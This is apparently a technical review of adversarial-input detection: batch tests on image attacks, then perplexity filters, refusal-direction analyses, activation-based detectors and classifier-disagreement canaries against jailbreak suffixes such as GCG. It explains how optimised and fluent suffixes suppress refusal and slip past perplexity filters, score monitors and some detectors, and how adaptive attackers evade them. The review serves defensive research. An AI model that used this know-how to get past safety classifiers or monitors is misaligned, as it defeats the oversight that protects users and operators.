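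USAD did better than SAMMD when the attacker had prepared the images on a different network from the one supplying the features. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with batches of 50, SAMMD's detection of AutoAttack fell from 99.5% to between 36.5% and 39.8%, while USAD's stayed at 100%. These results contrast with Gao and colleagues' earlier report that SAMMD still works in this situation.

Attackers can make a batch match the clean distribution closely enough to pass many such tests. A different informed attack reduced USAD's detection rate to 44.8% with batches of 50. Testing in batches still helped, because a recent detector that scores images individually caught none of that attack's images. Zhou and colleagues did not include a matched control, so their results don't show how attack-specific USAD is.

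### Batches with few attacked inputs

A real batch may contain only a few attacked inputs. If a fraction η of the batch is attacked, the formula for MMD² gives η² times the value for a fully attacked batch. The same holds for PCD, and VD shrinks at about the same rate. The random variation doesn't shrink with η, so a defender needs more data when η is small.

The relevant amount of data is N = nm/(n + m), where n is the number of clean reference inputs and m is the batch size. Zhou and colleagues show that the required N grows roughly as 1/η², where η is the share of attacked inputs, so detecting half the share requires an N about four times as large. Enlarging the batch can't always raise N enough, because N is smaller than n. With 100 reference images, N is about 33 for a batch of 50 and only about 91 for a batch of 1,000.

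Zhou and colleagues tested this with 100 reference images and attacks that changed each colour value by up to 8 steps. When 10% of the images were attacked, USAD flagged 65.0% of batches of 50 and 96.1% of batches of 1,000. The rates fell to 15.0% and 39.6% when 5% were attacked, and to 5.0% and 11.1%, not far above the false-alarm rate, when 2% were attacked. By the 1/η² rule, matching the 96.1% rate when only 1% of images are attacked would take an N of about 9,100, or roughly 18,000 reference images and an equally large batch.

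Combining the statistics can also weaken detection. Another experiment used changes of up to 4 steps and batches of 50 images, 10 of them attacked. VD alone flagged 77.8% of batches, while the combined test, USAD, flagged 35.0%. PCD alone flagged 6.6%, so including it probably added more noise than information.

### Why a rejection does not identify an attack

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics are not formally specific to attacks. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are equal, so rejecting it establishes only that they differ. An attacked batch and a batch from a new camera could have the same VD and receive the same p-value. To tell them apart, a defender would need to know how often attacks and harmless changes each produce such a value. The permutation test doesn't provide those rates because it uses only the reference set and the batch.

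To check what each statistic measures, Zhou and colleagues built a simple two-dimensional classifier and moved points around without attacking it. Spreading the points out raised VD from 0.004 to 0.218 and left PCD at zero. Moving them closer to the decision boundary raised PCD from zero to 1.64 and barely changed VD. Harmless inputs could therefore raise VD if they are unusually varied, or PCD if they are unusually hard to classify.

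Zhou and colleagues also tested a natural change, using CIFAR-10.1, a newer image set made to resemble CIFAR-10. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms and batches of 50, PCD flagged 7.8% of these harmless batches and VD flagged 9.8%. Both flagged every batch attacked with changes of up to 4 steps, and their AUROCs for separating attacked batches from CIFAR-10.1 batches were at least 99.9%. After they raised the thresholds to flag only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, PCD still flagged 99.6% of attacked batches and VD flagged 99.9%.

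This shows that both statistics can distinguish a strong attack from a mild natural change, but not whether they could still do so if the attack were weaker or the harmless change were larger, like the blurring that raised MMD so much in Grosse and colleagues' experiment. Zhou and colleagues did not report results for the combined test. Raising the threshold also requires examples of the harmless change in advance, which are harder to get for mixed traffic whose content keeps changing.

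One proposal is to replace the null hypothesis of equality with one that allows differences up to a chosen size. This would reduce alarms for small natural changes, but the test would still flag a large harmless change.

After an alarm, Rabanser and colleagues propose training a second classifier to distinguish the new batch from the reference data, then having someone label the inputs it most confidently assigns to the batch. If the original classifier gets many of these wrong, the change is harmful. In one test, photographs of objects from new angles set off the alarm, but the original classifier still labelled them accurately. The labels can therefore show whether a change causes errors, but errors don't prove an attack, because noise or unfamiliar objects can also cause them.

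## What an optimised suffix does to a language model that a random one does not

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability of each possible next token. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. People write some jailbreaks by hand, for example as role-play. They find others by optimisation, using an algorithm to search for a suffix, a string of tokens added after the request, that stops the model from refusing. The best-known of these algorithms is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), published in 2023. Its suffixes usually look like gibberish.

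The matched control for an optimised suffix is a random string of equal length, which a person would find just as odd.

### Perplexity

The simplest detectors for such suffixes use perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of t tokens x₁, …, xₜ, it is

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step.

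Suppose a request has 20 tokens and a perplexity of 20, and an attacker adds a suffix of 20 tokens that each have a probability of 1/100,000. Perplexity averages logarithms, so the whole prompt has a perplexity of √(20 × 100,000), or about 1,414. If the request has 80 tokens instead, the same suffix raises the perplexity to only about 110. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would flag the first prompt and pass the second. One remedy is a windowed filter, which splits the prompt into short chunks and flags it if any chunk has a high perplexity.

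### What the first filters caught

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and scored them with GPT-2, a small language model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and the rest scored above 200, except for a group that still carried GCG's starting suffix, a single symbol repeated twenty times. Those prompts scored below 18 because a model can predict the symbol after a few repetitions, so even a meaningless string can have a low perplexity.

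Alon and Kamfonas also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts, and some had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, spelling mistakes or languages other than English. To reduce false alarms, they trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length. Length helps because GCG prompts contain a whole request and a suffix, which makes them fairly long, unlike many of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which read like normal text. Length does not help to distinguish an optimised suffix from a random one of the same length.

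In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests without adversarial suffixes. Across five models, at most 1% of GCG prompts passed the plain filter and none passed the windowed one. The plain filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average and the windowed filter 8.9%, with a worst case of 16% for one model. They considered it untenable to reject about one harmless request in ten, but thought the filter could still help by sending suspicious prompts to further checks.

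Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to keep the suffix's perplexity low. The attack could almost always pass the plain filter, but only 20% of its prompts passed the windowed one, and at that pass rate the suffix worked about as well as no suffix. Shortening the suffix helped the attacker, and the best version passed the windowed filter 32% of the time. They attributed the filter's resistance to the weakness of the optimisers available for text, and left open whether stronger ones would be developed.

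### Random tokens are at least as improbable

The formula for perplexity doesn't involve refusal or harm, so random tokens should raise it too. Suppose each token of a suffix is drawn uniformly at random from a model's vocabulary of V tokens. The V probabilities that the model assigns at each step add up to 1, so they average 1/V. The average of their logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of their average, so the suffix's log-perplexity is at least log V on average. For GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens, this minimum corresponds to a perplexity of 50,257. Adding 20 tokens with that perplexity to a 20-token request with a perplexity of 20 would give the whole prompt a perplexity of about 1,000, which is around the threshold that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas.

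*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) points out that perplexity is the best possible statistic for finding random tokens. With a vocabulary of V tokens, every random string of n tokens has the same probability, 1/Vⁿ. Only the probability that the language model assigns to a string can therefore help show whether the string is random or came from the model, and for a fixed length this probability is equivalent to perplexity. The paper tested perplexity on strings that a GCG-based method had optimised as fingerprints, which model owners use to recognise copies of their models. It separated 128 of these strings almost perfectly from real user queries, although the strings were not meant to produce harmful answers.

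Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, measured the perplexity of random and optimised suffixes, averaged over three Qwen models. GCG suffixes for three target models scored 18,204, 29,885 and 689,161, while a string of random characters scored 871. Li and Liu also tested a perplexity filter with a threshold of 1,000 on whole prompts. They counted an attack as successful if any of eight suffixes worked, and every suffix came with a stock phrase that weakens refusal by itself. The filter cut the success rate of GCG from 64.7% to 1.0%, but that of the random strings only from 54.4% to 52.7%.

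The filter stopped GCG and passed the random strings, but the control was not well matched, so this result does not establish that the filter is attack-specific. The random string had 85 tokens, while the GCG suffixes had 19 to 34. More importantly, the string consisted of random characters, which come from a much smaller set than tokens do, so a model that has read a few of them can predict the next one more easily. Qwen models have vocabularies of about 150,000 tokens, and by the calculation above, suffixes of random tokens would typically score higher than two of the three GCG suffixes.

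Fluent attacks largely avoid the filter, which reduced the success rate of Li and Liu's own method only from 76.9% to 76.0%. Their method produces suffixes that read like polite phrases, the lowest-perplexity ones scoring between 18 and 42. They suggest that scoring the suffix separately from the request might help, but did not test this. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* takes a similar approach, scoring individual tokens and taking their context into account.

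Perplexity filters are still in use, and *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes them as established defences that attackers now have to get past in practice. It also argues that perplexities from different language models are not comparable. A perplexity filter makes gibberish suffixes less useful to attackers, but it can't distinguish an optimised string from a random one, or a fluent attack from an ordinary request.

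### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues looked for the difference inside the model. As in an image classifier, each layer of a language model computes a list of hidden features, usually called activations, and here there is one list for every token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. If μ is the average activation for the harmful instructions and ν the average for the harmless ones, the candidate direction is

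r = μ − ν

They computed r at every layer and at each of the fixed tokens that follow a user's instruction, then chose the candidate that best controlled refusal on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. Removing this direction from a model's activations had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless ones. They found such a direction in all 13 chat models they studied, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. When they added the direction to one model, it refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

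The cosine of the angle between an activation x and r measures how strongly a prompt expresses the direction:

cos(x, r) = x·r / (‖x‖ ‖r‖)

In an invented example with two features, harmful prompts average (4, 1) and harmless ones (0, 1), so r is (4, 0). The cosine with r is 0.97 for a prompt at (4, 1) and 0 for one at (0, 1). It is also 0 for a prompt at (0, 3), even though that prompt's second feature is three times the average.

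### The same request with an optimised and a random suffix

Arditi and colleagues then tested how a suffix affects this direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and found one optimised suffix that worked across such requests. They ran each instruction alone, with the optimised suffix, and with a fresh random suffix of the same length. At the last token of each prompt, just before the model starts its answer, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction. For comparison, they took the same measurement for 128 harmless instructions.

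The harmful instructions expressed the refusal direction strongly, both alone and with random suffixes, so adding text of this length was not enough to suppress the direction. With the optimised suffix, their cosine similarity with that direction fell to about the level of the harmless instructions.

Part of the effect has been traced to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful instruction. With the optimised suffix, they attended more to the suffix and less to the instruction, and their contributions to the refusal direction dropped. Random suffixes did not shift the heads' attention in this way.

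An optimised suffix suppresses the refusal direction, which moves the prompt towards normal values and makes the attack harder to detect as an anomaly. Random suffixes don't have this effect. A detector that flags prompts whose cosine with the refusal direction is unusual compared with harmless prompts would flag the plain harmful request, which the model would have refused anyway, but miss the same request with the optimised suffix, which is the one it needs to catch.

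The table combines this result with the perplexity results. Its last row uses a measurement by Li and Liu, who found that one of their suffixes moved the model's activations away from the refusal direction 2.5 times as far as a random suffix did.

| Prompt | Perplexity | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Low | Weak |
| Harmful request | Low | Strong |
| Harmful request with random tokens | High | Strong |
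| Harmful request with a gibberish optimised suffix | High | Weak |
| Harmful request with a fluent optimised suffix | Low | Weakened |

Among the rows, only the gibberish attack has both high perplexity and a weak refusal direction. But a harmless question that contains code or a rare language probably has both too, and the fluent attack scores much like a harmless request on both measures.

### How far the result extends

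Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed only one model and one suffix, and that their analysis doesn't fully explain how suffixes work. The model was the smallest of the 13. They note that earlier research found that adversarial suffixes leave a model's representation of harmfulness largely unchanged, unlike its representation of refusal. If so, the model's activations can still indicate that a prompt is harmful after a suffix has suppressed the sign of refusal.

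Later studies found related effects in other models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) examined why some suffixes also work on prompts or models they were not optimised for. Among the suffix's properties, the strongest factor across models was how far it pushed activations away from the refusal direction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. In two other models, refusal features became much less active when a reworded harmful request succeeded but changed little when the model still refused, which links the drop to the jailbreak's success and not merely to unusual wording. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), suffixes optimised against a separate safety classifier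 gave harmful prompts scores like those of safe ones.

The claim that refusal has a single direction now looks too simple. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In one model, cosines between pairs of directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to zero, so most of these directions are related but distinct. Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in several categories unrelated to safety.

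Adding any of the 11 directions, however, had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. They differed more in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details. The directions for safety and content policy also resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. Arditi and colleagues' result may therefore still hold for harmful requests, but a detector that measures only one direction could miss changes in the others.

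### A Mahalanobis detector on refusal directions

A detector can still use the refusal direction if it measures the direction at several points in the model, because an attack might produce a normal value at one layer and an abnormal one at another. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built a detector on this idea to replace JBShield. JBShield flags a prompt when its signals for toxic content and for jailbreaks are both high. Attackers have often evaded detectors that read a model's activations, including JBShield and Mahalanobis detectors, when they knew about them.

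The new detector computes a refusal direction at three of the 32 layers of the chat model Llama-3-8B. At each of these layers, it takes the cosine between the refusal direction and the activations of the last five tokens. The resulting 15 cosines form a fingerprint f(x) of the prompt. From 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, the detector learns the average fingerprint and the covariance matrix of each group. Its score is

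M(x) = min(d₊(x), d₋(x))

where d₊ and d₋ are the Mahalanobis distances from f(x) to the harmless and harmful averages. A harmful request that the model would refuse has a small d₋, so it doesn't raise an alarm. The detector flags only prompts whose fingerprints fit neither group, and it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

Derya and Sunar tested the detector on 164 prompts that they had optimised to suppress the refusal direction and evade JBShield. At the earliest of the three layers, these prompts had cosines near zero, between the values for harmless and harmful requests. By the last layer, they had moved towards the harmful group. Their median score was 7.1, compared with 2.7 for both ordinary groups. The AUROC was 99.5%. The detector caught all 164 prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate and 81% at a 1% rate.

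The paper describes the fingerprint as an attack-specific signal that is absent from raw activations, but the signal can't be literally absent, because the detector calculates the fingerprint from those activations. It is plausible, though, that a detector using thousands of raw features gives too little weight to the few combinations that matter. Testing this would require running the same Mahalanobis detector on raw activations and on fingerprints for the same prompts, and the paper's main results don't include that comparison.

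The evidence that the signal is attack-specific is also incomplete, because the main tests compare attacks with plain harmless and harmful prompts, not with prompts that have random suffixes. Arditi and colleagues' experiment suggests that a random suffix would leave a harmful request close to the harmful group, so the detector would not flag it, but the experiment used a different model and measured only the last token. The test on the 164 optimised prompts also favours the detector, because the attack directly manipulated the quantity that the detector measures.

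The detector's success rate varied widely across nine standard types of jailbreak, each tested with 50 prompts. It caught 88% of ordinary GCG prompts and 58% of those from PAIR, a method in which another language model rewrites a request in natural language until it succeeds. It also caught every prompt in Zulu and every prompt in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, although neither type uses an optimised suffix. The learned averages came from ordinary English instructions, so the detector may partly be responding to unfamiliar text. If so, it could also reject safe prompts that are unfamiliar.

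Derya and Sunar report that attackers who knew the detector succeeded on only 7% of prompts, using about 13 times as many optimisation steps as the attack on JBShield. This figure may overstate the detector's resistance. They describe the attack as pulling the fingerprint towards the harmless group, but their printed formula rewards moving it further away. Unless that is a misprint, the formula made it harder for the attack to evade the detector.

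### Differences at every layer

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for signs of jailbreaks in eight language models without choosing a direction in advance. For each layer, they arranged the activations in a three-way table of prompts, token positions and features, then summarised the table with 20 components. This gave each prompt one number per component, and they trained a simple classifier on these numbers to tell jailbreaks from benign prompts. Unlike an OOD detector, the classifier needs examples of jailbreaks for training.

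The classifiers performed well from the early layers onwards in all eight models. Attention patterns changed only in specific places. The average size of the activations was broadly similar for the two kinds of prompt, but differed consistently at particular layers and token positions. A detector that checks only the overall size of the activations could therefore miss these jailbreaks.

Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifiers to decide which layers to skip while a model was answering. They tested this on a model whose safety training had been removed, so that its existing refusals would not affect the result. Skipping these layers blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 benign prompts with normal answers. They counted a jailbreak as blocked if the answer was safe, broken or repetitive. Most of the 22 failures were role-play prompts that repeatedly reinforced the character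 the model was supposed to play. They caution that a layer where jailbreak and benign prompts are easy to separate does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

Almost all the jailbreaks in their data were instructions written by people, and none came from GCG or PAIR, so the results don't show whether an optimised suffix produces the same separation. The separation also appeared in models that had no safety training and so had not learned to refuse. The classifiers must therefore have been using something other than learned refusal, possibly the role-play wording or the subject of the prompts. A harmless role-play prompt with similar wording would be a useful control.

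## Disagreement between two safety classifiers

The last two detectors looked for attacks inside a single model, but a defender can also compare the outputs of two models. Many services run a safety classifier (the primary) alongside their chat model. The primary estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful and blocks the prompt if that probability is high. An attacker can optimise a suffix against the primary too, so that it rates a harmful prompt as safe. A second classifier that the attacker did not target (the canary) may still rate the prompt as harmful, and the disagreement can raise an alarm.

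The idea comes from work on images. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes detectors that measure how much several models disagree about an input, because one adversarial example may not fool them all. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) proposes training two classifiers to have different weaknesses and flagging an image x when |M₁(x) − M₂(x)| exceeds a threshold, where M₁ and M₂ are their outputs.

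Jun Wen Leong tested almost the same rule on text in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a preprint from June 2026, revised that October. Leong concludes that the signal is specific to attacks. The experiments show that strange-looking text alone doesn't trigger the signal, but they don't rule out the simpler explanation that it appears whenever the primary classifier makes a mistake.

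### How the alarm works

The primary is a version of DeBERTa, a small language model with 86 million parameters, which Leong trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The three canaries are Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Text-Moderation has the same architecture and size as the primary and was trained on the same collection of prompts, but started from a different model. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are about a hundred times larger and, like chat models, work by generating text.

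Each classifier gives a prompt x a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful). If f_A is the primary's score and f_B the canary's, the gap is

g(x) = |f_B(x) − f_A(x)|

The alarm sounds when the gap exceeds the 95th percentile of gaps on clean inputs, so about 5% of clean inputs trigger it.

Leong ran GCG against DeBERTa on 100 harmful prompts, adding a 20-token suffix to each. DeBERTa scored 49 of the resulting prompts below 0.5, its blocking threshold. Two of these had scored below 0.5 before the attack, so the attack succeeded 47 times. Leong kept all 49 for the main experiment because a canary has to check whatever the primary lets through.

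### Random suffixes and the other pairs

As a matched control, Leong added 20 random tokens to the same prompts. The table gives the results with Llama Guard as the canary.

| Suffix | Mean gap | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised with GCG | 0.784 | 37 of 49 (75.5%) |
| Random tokens | 0.213 | 6 of 49 (12.2%) |

The samples are small, but the difference between the two alarm rates is too large to be chance, with 95% confidence intervals of 62% to 85% and 6% to 24%. Unlike a perplexity filter, this alarm rarely goes off for random tokens, which also left the refusal direction in place.

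Leong then compared GCG and random suffixes for all six pairs of the four classifiers. Because there were six tests, the threshold for significance was a p-value below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The differences were significant for the three pairs that include DeBERTa, with p-values between about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ for Text-Moderation and 0.0023 for ShieldGemma. The three pairs without DeBERTa had p-values of 0.32, 0.72 and 0.86. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, for example, disagreed about as much over prompts with GCG suffixes as over those with random ones. With a sample of 49, the tests could have missed a small difference, but the results suggest that the gap widens because DeBERTa's score falls, not because the canaries react to the suffix.

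### A monitor of the primary's own scores

A defence could use less compute by omitting the canary and monitoring the distribution of the primary's scores for changes. This is a batch test like those for images, applied to a moving window of recent prompts. Leong's version compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from safe prompts, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the shares of recent and reference scores below that cut-off. If 95% of the reference scores but only 70% of the recent ones are below 0.1, the statistic is at least 0.25.

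Leong fed this monitor a stream of safe prompts followed by 22 GCG prompts that had fooled DeBERTa. The monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs, which differed in window size and random seed. A successful attack lowers DeBERTa's score to about 0.01, which is typical of safe prompts, so the score looks more normal the better the attack works. Llama Guard's scores averaged 0.78 on the same 22 prompts and 0.05 on safe prompts. A monitor of Llama Guard's scores raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs.

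The test was hard for any monitor of this kind because it had only 22 attacked prompts. If each appears once in a stream, they fill only 11% of a window of 200 and can raise the statistic by at most about 0.11, however extreme their scores are. Llama Guard's alarm threshold at that window size was about 0.16, which would explain why the monitor of its scores missed most attacks even though the scores changed greatly. Leong also found that the software had cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the suffix from 4 of the 22 prompts. DeBERTa scored those four between 0.75 and 1.00, but they were too few to trigger the alarm. The scores are therefore better evidence than the count of 38 misses. A monitor of DeBERTa's scores has little to detect when every attacked prompt scores 0.01, and it also raises more false alarms on mixed traffic.

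### More canaries, and different ones

Text-Moderation was the best single canary and caught 46 of the 49 inputs (93.9%). Raising an alarm when either Text-Moderation or Llama Guard disagreed with the primary caught 48 (98.0%), and adding ShieldGemma caught no more.

Each extra canary also produces its own false alarms. If two canaries each have a 5% false-alarm rate, their combined rate is between 5% and 10%, or 9.75% if their false alarms are independent. Leong did not raise the thresholds to compensate, so the improvement from 93.9% to 98.0%, a difference of two inputs, came with more false alarms.

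Leong takes the plateau at 98.0% as a sign that the canaries tend to miss the same inputs, since two independent canaries that each caught 93.9% would together catch 99.6%. However, only Text-Moderation caught 93.9%, while Llama Guard caught 75.5%. Text-Moderation missed 3 of the 49 inputs and Llama Guard missed 12, so if their misses were independent, they would both miss 3 × 12/49, or 0.7 inputs, on average. They both missed one, which is no evidence of a shared weakness. Shared errors are still a reasonable worry, because two classifiers that wrongly pass the same prompt produce no gap. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which language models from different vendors, when both were wrong, gave the same answer most of the time.

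Leong found no clear benefit from using a canary with a different architecture, though one might expect it to have different weaknesses. The largest mean gap, 0.899, was between DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, which share an architecture. Whether a pair shared an architecture explained only 1.1% of the variance in the gaps (p = 0.07).

The 1.1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The reported statistics imply about 294 measurements (49 inputs times six pairs), so the calculation appears to include the three pairs without DeBERTa. The attack hardly affects those pairs, so including them dilutes any effect of architecture. Among the three pairs with DeBERTa, the canary with the same architecture did best, but there was only one such canary. Leong also cautions that the six pairs are not independent tests, because they reuse the same four models and the same prompts.

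*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) likewise found that, in vision models, disagreement worked best as a signal between models with similar architectures. This was because the attack carried over to the similar model but changed its output in a different way, for instance by altering the number of objects it detected, whereas in Leong's experiment the useful canary is one that the attack does not affect.

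A canary can also be too similar to the main model, or too inaccurate, to be useful. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared a small language model with a copy that stores its weights at lower precision, and used disagreement between them to find wrong answers. Disagreement did not measurably outperform the model's own entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, which had an AUROC of 68.2% and takes no extra compute. When the copy's precision was so low that its answers were nearly random, one of the disagreement scores had an AUROC of 41%, worse than guessing, because the copy disagreed most with the model's confident answers.

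### The inputs were selected because the primary failed

The GCG inputs and the random-suffix inputs differ in how they were selected as well as in how their suffixes were made. Leong kept only the GCG inputs with a primary score below 0.5 and applied no such filter to the random-suffix inputs.

Suppose the canary scores a harmful prompt 0.80 whatever text follows it. An optimised suffix lowers the primary's score to 0.01, so the gap is 0.79. With random tokens instead, the primary still scores the prompt 0.95, and the gap is 0.15. An alarm threshold of 0.5 would therefore catch only the optimised suffix, even though the canary's score contains no information about the suffix. These numbers are invented, but the two gaps are close to the measured averages of 0.784 and 0.213.

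If the primary has been fooled, a canary that has not been fooled must disagree with it, so the 75.5% alarm rate largely measures how often Llama Guard recognises the underlying request as harmful. The 22 prompts from the monitoring experiment fit this reading, since Llama Guard scored 18 of them (82%) above 0.5.

The formula also ignores which model's score is higher. If the primary gives a harmful prompt 0.95 and the canary gives it 0.05, the gap is 0.90 and the alarm sounds, even though the primary classified the prompt correctly. Some of the six alarms on random suffixes may have happened this way. On the same prompts, a successful GCG suffix would leave both scores low, so the alarm would not sound.

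A canary classifier that finds the primary classifier's mistakes is useful to a defender whatever causes them. The cause matters when the defender decides how to respond, such as whether to block a user for attempting an attack. An alarm means only that one of the two classifiers is wrong, so it justifies looking at the prompt again but is weak grounds for accusing the user.

### Two missing controls

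Two further groups of inputs would help to separate the explanations. One is failed GCG suffixes, which came from the same optimisation as the successful ones but left DeBERTa's score at or above 0.5 in 51 of Leong's 100 attempts. The alarm should sound for many of these suffixes if it responds to optimisation, but only about as often as it does for random tokens, which is rarely, if it responds to the primary classifier being fooled.

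The other group is the primary classifier's natural errors, which are prompts it misjudges without any attack. The table uses invented scores to show what to expect if the alarm only indicates that the primary is wrong.

| Input | Primary | Canary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt with a successful GCG suffix | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Harmful prompt with a failed GCG suffix | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
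| Harmful prompt that the primary misses without an attack | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Harmless prompt that the primary wrongly flags | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Leong's data offer some limited evidence on natural errors. DeBERTa had already passed two of the 49 prompts before the attack. The best pair of canaries caught all but one of the 49, so they caught at least one of those two. This is weak evidence, because both prompts also carried a GCG suffix by then. In a separate test, a language model repeatedly reworded 30 harmful prompts in natural language to get them past DeBERTa. Only one got through, and the canary, OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, gave it the maximum score of 1.0. A fluent prompt with no suffix can therefore produce the same disagreement as a GCG attack.

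Other researchers use disagreement between models to find ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model to measure how unlikely the first model's answer is, and treats a very unlikely answer as a sign of a mistake. The method needs no correct answers for comparison. *CorrectGuard* (2026) used outside models to predict when a safety classifier had made a mistake. The outside models could do this even on kinds of data they had not been trained on, but they helped less when the classifier was more accurate.

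Natural errors can cause frequent disagreement. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that WildGuard, a seven-billion-parameter safety classifier, correctly classified only 77% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. A canary that classified nearly all of these prompts correctly would disagree with WildGuard about most of the other 23%.

Two classifiers can also disagree when each correctly applies its own standards. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that safety classifiers and their benchmarks follow inconsistent policies. For example, some benchmarks allow borderline prompts on the assumption that the chat model will answer them safely.

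*MUSE* (2026) compared how WildGuard and the language model gpt-5.2 judged whether a chat model's answers were harmful. The two agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 single exchanges but only 62.1% of 290 longer conversations, although no one had optimised an attack against either judge. Answers that gave only some of what the user wanted explain part of the gap, since agreement on the longer conversations rose to 77.9% when these also counted as harmful. An alarm triggered by disagreement and calibrated on single questions could therefore go off far more often in longer conversations, even when no one is attacking the classifier.

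### Why detection fell to 2%

In another of Leong's experiments, the alarm caught only 1 of 50 harmful prompts. The primary was gpt-4o-mini and the canary was gpt-4.1, a larger OpenAI model. The alarm missed all 20 harmful prompts with GCG suffixes, which were optimised against DeBERTa, and caught one of the 30 without a suffix. None of the 150 harmless prompts set it off.

The primary would have blocked most of the harmful prompts by itself, so the low figure doesn't mean that 49 of them got through. On average, the primary gave them a score of 0.81 and the canary gave them 0.78, so both models generally still classified them as harmful. The suffixes had been optimised against a different classifier and did not transfer to the primary. Because both models were generally right, their scores differed by only 0.126 on average.

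These 20 prompts come close to the missing control of failed suffixes, because they contained optimised text that didn't fool the primary. None of them raised an alarm. The match isn't exact, since the suffixes had succeeded against DeBERTa and failed only when moved to another model. With only 20 prompts, the true alarm rate could also be as high as 16%. Still, the result is what one would expect if the alarm depends on whether the primary has been fooled, not on whether someone has attacked it.

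The experiment also means that a defender can't use this alarm to count attacks, because an attacker who tries a thousand suffixes and fails each time may never set it off.

### Large language models as canaries

Leong also used general-purpose language models as canaries for DeBERTa, asking each to rate a prompt's risk from 0 to 1. The weights of these models are secret, so an attacker can't compute how to change their scores as GCG does with DeBERTa. Of the 49 inputs that DeBERTa passed, gpt-4o-mini detected 41 (83.7%). It gave false alarms on 7 of 1,000 harmless prompts (0.7%).

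These figures use a different rule, which raises an alarm when the canary's score is at least 0.5 and the primary's is below 0.5. A canary score of 0.51 and a primary score of 0.49 trigger it, but scores of 0.95 and 0.55 do not, even though they are much further apart. The rule avoids useless alarms on prompts that the primary already blocks, but it means that 83.7% cannot be compared directly with Llama Guard's 75.5%.

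The 49 inputs were selected to have a primary score below 0.5, so they all meet half of this rule's condition. The detection rate is therefore just the share of these harmful prompts that gpt-4o-mini rates at 0.5 or more.

The language models' scores depend mostly on the request and little on the suffix, as several comparisons confirm. Leong gave 20 of the models the same harmful prompts with and without the GCG suffix, and the median change in a model's average score was only 0.035. Shuffling the characters of the suffix made no significant difference for 15 of the 20 models, and the other five, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, rated the shuffled text slightly more suspicious than the original. When Leong attached GCG suffixes to 20 harmless prompts, the more expensive model gpt-5.1 flagged none of them, though a detector specific to attacks might be expected to flag the suffix.

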